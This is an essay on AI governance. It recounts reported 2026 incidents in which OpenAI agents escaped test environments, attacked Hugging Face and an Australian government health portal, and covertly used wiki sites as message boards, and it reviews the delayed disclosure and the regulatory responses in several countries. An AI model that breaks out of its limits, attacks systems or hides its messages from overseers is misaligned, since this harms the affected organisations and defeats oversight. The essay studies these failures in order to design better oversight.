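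Services Australia's staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, after a weekend. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two days later.

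The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach after 93 days, 84 of them before OpenAI's email and nine after it. The government could have saved a few days by handling the email faster, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also asked why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

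Kwon apologised and explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling those affected. A hasty report can be wrong and cause needless alarm, but a company can send a short notice at once and the details later. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to "inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the company now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

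OpenAI had a chance to tell a senior minister about the breach in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for weeks by then, but Altman may not have known.

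No Australian law specifically required an AI company to report such an incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce considered whether OpenAI's agent had broken the country's laws against computer intrusion. According to HeadTopics, the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim was a government agency, so the government could presumably have made that report itself.

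The government has moved faster on changing the rules. On 10 November, two months after the email, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise companies and test their models. Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Companies that report incidents promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, which fits the pyramid because it rewards cooperation at the base.

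The headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the decision sound more final than it was. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is to "consider" compulsory reporting within a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. Legislation could follow in 2027. Although the government criticised OpenAI for telling it too little, too late, it kept the review's findings secret, and the emails became public only after a senator asked for them.

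### What journalists and researchers found

Reporters and independent researchers brought other cases to light. In early September, after a news report about a German site, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used communally edited websites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Within days, outside researchers said they had found at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

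OpenAI reported the German case to EU regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). Such reports go to the regulator rather than the public, so outsiders can't easily tell what the AI Office did with this one.

OpenAI told the news site CTech that no established standard covers what companies should disclose when a model does something they didn't intend. A reporting law could set one, but regulators who relied only on companies' reports would still miss whatever the companies don't notice or don't consider serious, so they also need to hear from victims, researchers and employees. The United States has no federal AI regulator. If one had existed, Hugging Face and the FBI could have told it about the July attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

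### What the oversight bodies can do

The closest thing to a federal AI regulator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models before release if developers agree, and can advise them, but it can't demand access, impose a fine or stop a release. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day searching its own records for misbehaving agents, a rate that would reach $10 million in less than three weeks.

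OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries, and give it computers for testing models with classified information. It also wants CAISI's duties to grow only as fast as its staff and funding. This is sensible, since an agency that takes on more work than it can do soon loses credibility. But OpenAI also proposes letting developers release a model if CAISI misses a deadline. Under the two proposals together, Congress could weaken oversight without changing the law, by cutting CAISI's budget for testers.

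The UK AI Security Institute is larger. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is also good at spotting dangerous abilities. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it cited the institute's tests, which had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long, complex cyber operations. The tests had measured roughly the right danger, but the institute had no authority over how an American company set up its experiments, so it has to rely on others to act on the problems it finds.

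The EU's AI Office has the most authority. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents and inspect models, along with its power to impose fines. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count, but many of them work on research, investment and other parts of the AI Act. It also depends on companies taking its deadlines seriously. Its first cases will show whether its officials can get an American developer to stop a risky test as well as describe one afterwards.

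The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton, his intelligence director, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. No audit findings under the accord are public.

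An auditor could still help with the first ability if the companies give it enough access and the government sees the results. The accord may also have more legal effect than its signatories intended. If a company falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive, and the claim might also breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Neither the FTC nor SB 53 would help if a company followed the accord but its auditor asked only easy questions.

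Congress has done more to prepare for oversight than to carry it out. In November, Democrats and Republicans in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. According to Lau and colleagues, it plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response. Democrats say their oversight next year will cover how companies disclose safety incidents. The incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so those chairs will largely decide how much Congress learns.

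### Whether government can keep up

Many people doubt that any government can supervise technology that changes this fast. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now take about ten hours to exploit a newly found weakness, down from about two and a half years. The Australian government took more than three times that long to open an email.

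The objection holds for emergencies. No official could have stopped the Hugging Face attack while it was under way, and it would be a mistake to design a law that relies on officials to do so. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Only someone inside the company can act that quickly, so emergency response belongs to the lowest of Ostrom's nested layers.

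Other decisions leave more time, such as whether tests may resume after a breach, whether a company's repairs are good enough, and whether its rivals need the same safeguards. OpenAI made these decisions about its own conduct over days or weeks, which is long enough for a competent agency to take part. Slow work also wasn't the main reason governments failed in 2026, since officials who hear about a breach after 84 days will be late even if they work quickly.

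The resident evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept could shorten that delay. An evaluator on site in May might have heard about the agents' messages from the team that noticed them. But if the evaluator's contract required silence, the evaluator could not have told the government. A statute could give evaluators the right to report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's consent, and protect them from losing access for doing so.

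Evaluators can't read everything, either. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's wider review covers around 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. Oversight at this scale will depend on AI tools, so evaluators need enough computing power of their own to check a developer's conclusions with a different company's model.

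Licensed auditors work more slowly but could cover more companies. An annual audit can check whether a warning reaches the people who can stop a test, which is where OpenAI failed between May and July, though it won't catch an attack that lasts three days. An auditor could run a drill by raising a false alarm without notice and timing the response. The main drawback is that few qualified auditors exist yet.

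A law can also tighten automatically as models improve, so that the legislature doesn't have to vote on each new model. OpenAI's rules have worked this way since the attack. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, software must monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. For models in the stronger Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. A statute could add stricter requirements, such as an outside inspection before a company restarts tests after a breakout.

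It is hard to decide when a model has reached the next step, as Anthropic's long trouble with its research threshold shows. A legislature could make this easier by presuming that every new flagship model has reached it unless the developer proves otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to measure their models early and well, because doubt would delay them. Some harmless models would face needless restrictions, but only for a few weeks.

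Australia may be the first to try something similar. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties that the Australian government will consider for AI companies, including reporting incidents promptly, having models independently assessed, and responding when standards change. That last duty could let a regulator tighten the rules without waiting for parliament. But Australia has no frontier developer, so the regulator would have to get most of its evidence from companies in California.

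## Whether overlapping authorities make AI development safer

When a frontier model breaks out of a test environment, officials in Sacramento, Brussels, Washington and Canberra may all question its developer. Having several authorities could make AI development safer, because each may catch a danger that the others miss. It could also complicate development without making it safer, if none of them has the information or power to stop a danger.

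The best-known argument for many authorities comes from Elinor Ostrom's late work on climate change. When global negotiations stalled, she led scholars in looking for policies that would work on a smaller scale (Cole 2015, *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*). She made her case in a World Bank report, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), and in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). She thought the world needed a treaty, but that cities, states and groups of countries shouldn't wait for one. They could try different rules at once, learn from each other's results and notice each other's failures. She also thought people would accept the burden more readily if they trusted others to share it, and that this trust grows more easily in smaller units.

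*When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI prototypes and fellowships, applies these ideas to AI by proposing to leave most questions about how people use it to professional bodies, universities and open-source communities. The essay makes an exception for the security of frontier models' weights and for thresholds on certain dangerous capabilities, which it argues need some coordination by one or more states. Company safety frameworks mostly cover those two subjects, so even this defence of polycentric governance does not extend to much of frontier safety.

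### Learning from different rules

A policy experiment teaches something only if someone measures the result and shares it. Ostrom gives the example of Sacramento's electricity utility, which sent 35,000 randomly chosen customers a bill that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. After six months, these customers had cut their use by 2% more than customers with ordinary bills. Other utilities could copy the bill with a fair idea of what to expect.

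Rules on frontier AI can't be tested as cleanly, because developers tend to follow one policy everywhere and the accidents that matter most are rare. If a rule halved each developer's yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent an average of one disaster per developer every 200 years, or about one every 17 years across twelve developers. Measuring that effect would also mean waiting for disasters to happen, which nobody should want.

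Regulators can measure other things sooner, such as how quickly companies report incidents or how often outsiders get past the companies' safeguards. But much of this information is confidential. California receives private summaries of the risks from internal models, and the EU's AI Office reads frameworks that the public sees only in summary. Both regulators would learn more if they could compare what they receive. Legislators do copy from each other, but this doesn't show that the copied rules work. New York, for example, adopted California's revenue threshold before anyone knew whether California's rule worked.

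### Catching what others miss

Canada's fisheries department managed northern cod with a model that scientists later found to be flawed. Ostrom recounts that local fishers questioned the model in the late 1980s and predicted a collapse, but the government assured them that it was right. The stock collapsed in 1992. The fishers had seen the danger but had no authority over the catch.

Adding a second regulator helps most when it works independently of the first and neither relaxes because the other exists. Suppose one regulator catches 60% of serious breaches. A second, equally effective and independent, would catch 60% of those the first missed, bringing the total to 84%. But if both rely on the same report from the company, they will miss the same breaches, and the total will stay at 60%. If each relaxes because it expects the other to act, and each independently catches only 35%, together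 they will catch about 58%, less than one attentive regulator would catch alone.

The incidents of 2026 offer some support for overlap. Hugging Face, journalists and outside researchers all found traces of OpenAI's agents independently, while government offices mostly relied on the company to tell them. Another office relying on the same notice from OpenAI would have added little. But there is no public sign that officials held back because they expected someone else to act.

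### Trust and local knowledge

*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, which extends Ostrom's argument, lists at least six advantages of polycentric systems, including perceived legitimacy. Ostrom's own evidence suggests that trust needs to be backed by regular checks. She and two colleagues studied 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries and found that a forest's condition depended more on whether the group regularly monitored it and punished rule-breakers than on the group's social capital, dependence on the forest or formal organisation.

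Cosmos Institute's argument relies more on knowledge than on trust. Oncologists learn which mistakes an AI model makes by using it with patients, and a central regulator can't have that knowledge in advance. Without waiting for a legislature, a medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and an insurer can charge more to doctors who ignore professional norms.

A reader commenting on the essay makes the good objection that the communities Ostrom studied both used a resource and wanted to preserve it, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge driverless cars might call them unsafe to protect their jobs. Oncologists also have jobs to protect, so while their knowledge is a reason to consult them and let them set conditions of use, someone without a stake should also look at the evidence.

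For frontier AI development, it isn't obvious which rules count as local. A California law is local to a developer in San Francisco, but not to a patient in Kenya who could suffer from its mistakes. Developers also need to trust distant rivals. Ostrom warned that people who fear they are contributing while others free ride put more effort into pretending to comply. A company in Paris that can't see what a company in Hangzhou is doing may well have that fear.

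### Choosing the easiest forum

If several authorities deal with the same subject, companies and governments can look for the one most likely to give them what they want, a practice known as forum shopping. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes its history. Rich countries resisted a UN trade body's attempts to deal with intellectual property, and moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

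Weaker parties can also gain by changing forums. When UN talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments left and negotiated the Ottawa Treaty, which banned the mines. Supporters of frontier AI laws have likewise got more from three state legislatures than from Congress.

An AI developer can't escape EU law while it sells in Europe, but it has more choice over where it tests a model and which voluntary schemes it joins. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Developers may also be able to choose their auditors. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, reports that producers of organic food can pick favourable labels or auditors. California's law on AI auditors also lets companies choose, although the state can refuse to recognise a bad auditor.

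Overlapping rules also cost more to follow. Ostrom acknowledged that inconsistent policies could leave a new technology with too small a market to justify the investment. Suppose a company spends $200,000 on paperwork in each of ten places. The $2 million total would be 20% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion. Laws on frontier AI exempt small companies from most duties, so this is a bigger problem for a start-up that sells medical software than for one that develops frontier models. The companies with the most lawyers will often be the best at navigating incompatible rules, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* predicts that the companies that learn to do this will shape AI's future.

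The companies' critics have the same problem. Cihon and colleagues point out that meetings scattered around the world are a burden for civil society groups. A large developer can send someone to every meeting, but a charity with two employees has to choose, so adding forums can reduce the number of objections raised in each one.

### Weakest links

So far the argument has treated safety as something that grows a little whenever anyone contributes. That is true of some problems but not others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three ways in which individual efforts combine into a shared benefit:

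- In a summed-effort good, everyone's contributions add up, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.
- A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. A sea wall protects an island only up to the height of its lowest stretch.
- With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Once one team has found a vaccine that works, the failed attempts of other teams don't matter.

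The economist Scott Barrett later applied the same distinction to problems between countries. Smallpox, for example, remained a threat everywhere until the last country had eliminated it.

A hypothetical example with three AI developers shows why the distinction matters. A and B each have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and C has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes one that year is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.8%, so the chance of at least one accident is about 5.2%.

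| Change | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| A and B halve their risks | 5.1% |
| C halves its risk | 2.7% |
| C becomes as careful as A and B | 0.3% |

Governments could spend years making A and B twice as safe and barely reduce the total risk. Those improvements still help slightly, so this isn't a pure weakest-link good. Cornes (2007) calls such cases "weaker link", with Hirshleifer's pure weakest-link case as the extreme.

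Hirshleifer shows that people tend to underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary summed-effort goods, because anyone who does less than the others lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. Underprovision is worst for best-shot goods, where people are tempted to wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report that their experiments strongly confirmed this pattern.

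Developers shouldn't take much comfort from it. C may gain so much from being fast that it accepts a risk A and B would refuse. C's costs are also hard for the others to see, and Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that if participants know only their own costs, even the best outcome of the weakest-link game is inefficient. In a pure weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, which is close to the logic of the competitor clauses in company safety frameworks. However, *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that suitable institutional arrangements between countries increase cooperation on weaker-link goods, and that some of these arrangements are self-enforcing.

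### Sorting the problems

Medical use of AI is mostly a summed-effort problem. If one hospital checks its diagnostic software more carefully, its own patients benefit even if other hospitals do nothing. Hospitals can try different methods, and a mistake at one usually does limited damage. Polycentric governance suits medical AI well, provided that doctors publish what they find.

Model theft is closer to a weakest-link problem. If companies A, B and C all have models that could help someone make a weapon, a thief needs to steal only one, and will probably try the company with the worst security. But if A's model is far more capable than the others, A's security matters most.

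Preventing loss of control involves two types of public good. Preventing an escape depends heavily on the least careful developer. Research into how to control a model is a best-shot good, meaning that one team's success can benefit everyone, if the method works on other companies' models and its inventor shares it. Having many independent teams makes such a success more likely. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. However, each company would rather let another pay for the work, which is a good argument for public funding. Governments could encourage variety in research on control while requiring a common standard for tests in which a model might escape.

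### The debate over one global body

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They looked at how other international institutions had fared and found two considerations in favour of centralisation, two against it, and two that depend on how the institution is designed.

A central body can have more political power than several overlapping ones. The WTO's rules became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Where no body had such authority, treaties could work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of certain refrigerants even though they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on a remedy. But the WTO's influence is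 also a reason to worry about creating a powerful AI body, because it discouraged others from making rules that might have been useful.

Efficiency is the other point in favour, because a single body saves governments and campaigners from paying for the same work several times.

Central institutions, however, are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. At C's current level of risk, the chance of at least one accident in those eleven years would be about 44%. A single body also lets lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place, although the powerful have an advantage in a scattered system too, because they can afford to send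 people everywhere.

The remaining objection is that stricter international rules tend to attract fewer countries. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement of 2015 so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The countries that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept strict rules on it. At the G7 in 2019, the United States blocked a proposal by Canada and France for an international AI panel, and the talks moved to the OECD.

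Either overlapping authorities or a central body could prove better at limiting forum shopping and improving coordination. A good central body might do both, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate on their own. Regional and bilateral trade agreements, for example, eventually came together in the WTO, though it took decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, and proposed monitoring whether the various bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own. The record since 2020 is mixed. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois contradict each other very little, and lawmakers have borrowed from companies and from one another. But gaps have been slow to close,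 and no American reporting rule clearly covered the attack on Hugging Face.

### What happened to emissions

Climate policy is the largest test of whether many separate efforts can add up. In 2010, Ostrom cited 1,026 American mayors who had promised to cut emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, ten eastern states that were auctioning emission permits for power plants, and an EU permit market that covered around 12,000 industrial sites. She wrote that the results were "slowly cumulating" but hadn't yet produced a major reduction in global emissions.

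Her evidence on actual emissions is thin. She credits the EU market with a substantial reduction and cites a 2% fall in carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2005, but the market opened only in 2005, so it can't explain much of that fall. The mayors' figure counts promises. Production may also have moved to countries with looser rules, which she calls leakage, so higher emissions elsewhere could offset part of a fall in Europe. Global emissions have risen further since she wrote.

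Schiff finds that most countries have also missed the climate targets they pledged to meet, and blames the lack of enforcement and the ease of leaving the agreements. He considers AI governance closer to the climate model, with its shared goals at the top and wide freedom below, than to the other three he examined.

This doesn't prove that a central authority would have done better, since there was no enforceable global treaty to compare against. Global schemes have also failed. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants. The credits were worth so much that some factories appear to have produced the gas in order to destroy it. According to research that Ostrom cites, payments exceeded €4.7 billion for work that should have cost about €100 million. In a sample of 93 projects under the same scheme,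 most of the consultants who were supposed to verify the reductions were overworked and lacked the necessary knowledge. Governments that are about to rely on newly licensed AI auditors could face the same problem.

Separate efforts are also better suited to climate change than to AI accidents. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that Toronto doesn't emit lowers total emissions by a tonne, whatever Houston does. In the three-developer example, A's extra care barely reduces the risk of an accident unless C changes too.

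### Three designs compared

Aviation combines central rules with many authorities. Schiff describes how a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets standards for more than 190 member states, while national regulators enforce them. The agency audits each country's oversight, though quality still varies. The United States has controlled air pollution in a similar way. Ostrom praises local governments for helping to cut fine-particle pollution by about a third across 51 metropolitan areas in the 1980s and 1990s. But federal law helped too, by setting national standards for clean air and leaving states and cities much of the choice of how to meet them.

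The same division of work is possible for AI. Suppose the governments of A, B and C want to limit each developer's yearly accident risk, and the strictest limit that C's government will accept is 3%. If 3% is a shared minimum standard, A and B can keep their stricter laws and stay at 0.1%, so the total risk falls from 5.2% to 3.2%. If a central body instead makes 3% the only rule and A and B relax to that level, the total rises to 8.7%, which is worse than having no common rule. A central limit of 0.1% would reduce the total to 0.3% if everyone obeyed, but C's government won't join, so the total stays at 5.2%.

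| | One central body | Many centres alone | Many centres under shared minimum rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical use | One approval for all countries, but slow to reflect what doctors learn | Doctors and hospitals adapt quickly, but makers repeat their paperwork | Doctors still adapt, and countries accept each other's test results |
| Model theft | One strict standard, if every developer's country joins | Thieves can pick the least protected company | A basic level of security everywhere, and more where a country requires it |
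| Loss of control | One authority can halt every developer, but its mistakes affect all of them | A regulator can halt only the developers within its reach | Every regulator can halt a dangerous test and must warn the others |
| Accident risk in the example | 0.3% to 8.7% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

The numbers are invented, and no regulator can measure an accident risk precisely enough to enforce a 3% limit. Real minimum rules would have to cover what inspectors can check, such as how a company guards its weights and how soon it reports an escape. Minimum rules can also start lenient and tighten. Cihon and colleagues observe that successful agreements, such as those on trade and the ozone layer, tended to gain members and become stricter over time. If C's government later accepted a 1% limit, the total would fall to 1.2%.

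Shared minimum rules still depend on C's government agreeing to them. In aviation, countries can apply pressure simply by refusing to let an unsafe airline land. The countries that host A and B could similarly bar C from their markets or stop selling it advanced chips. That would hurt a company that needs foreign customers or hardware, but C might still be able to train a dangerous model at home with the chips it already has.
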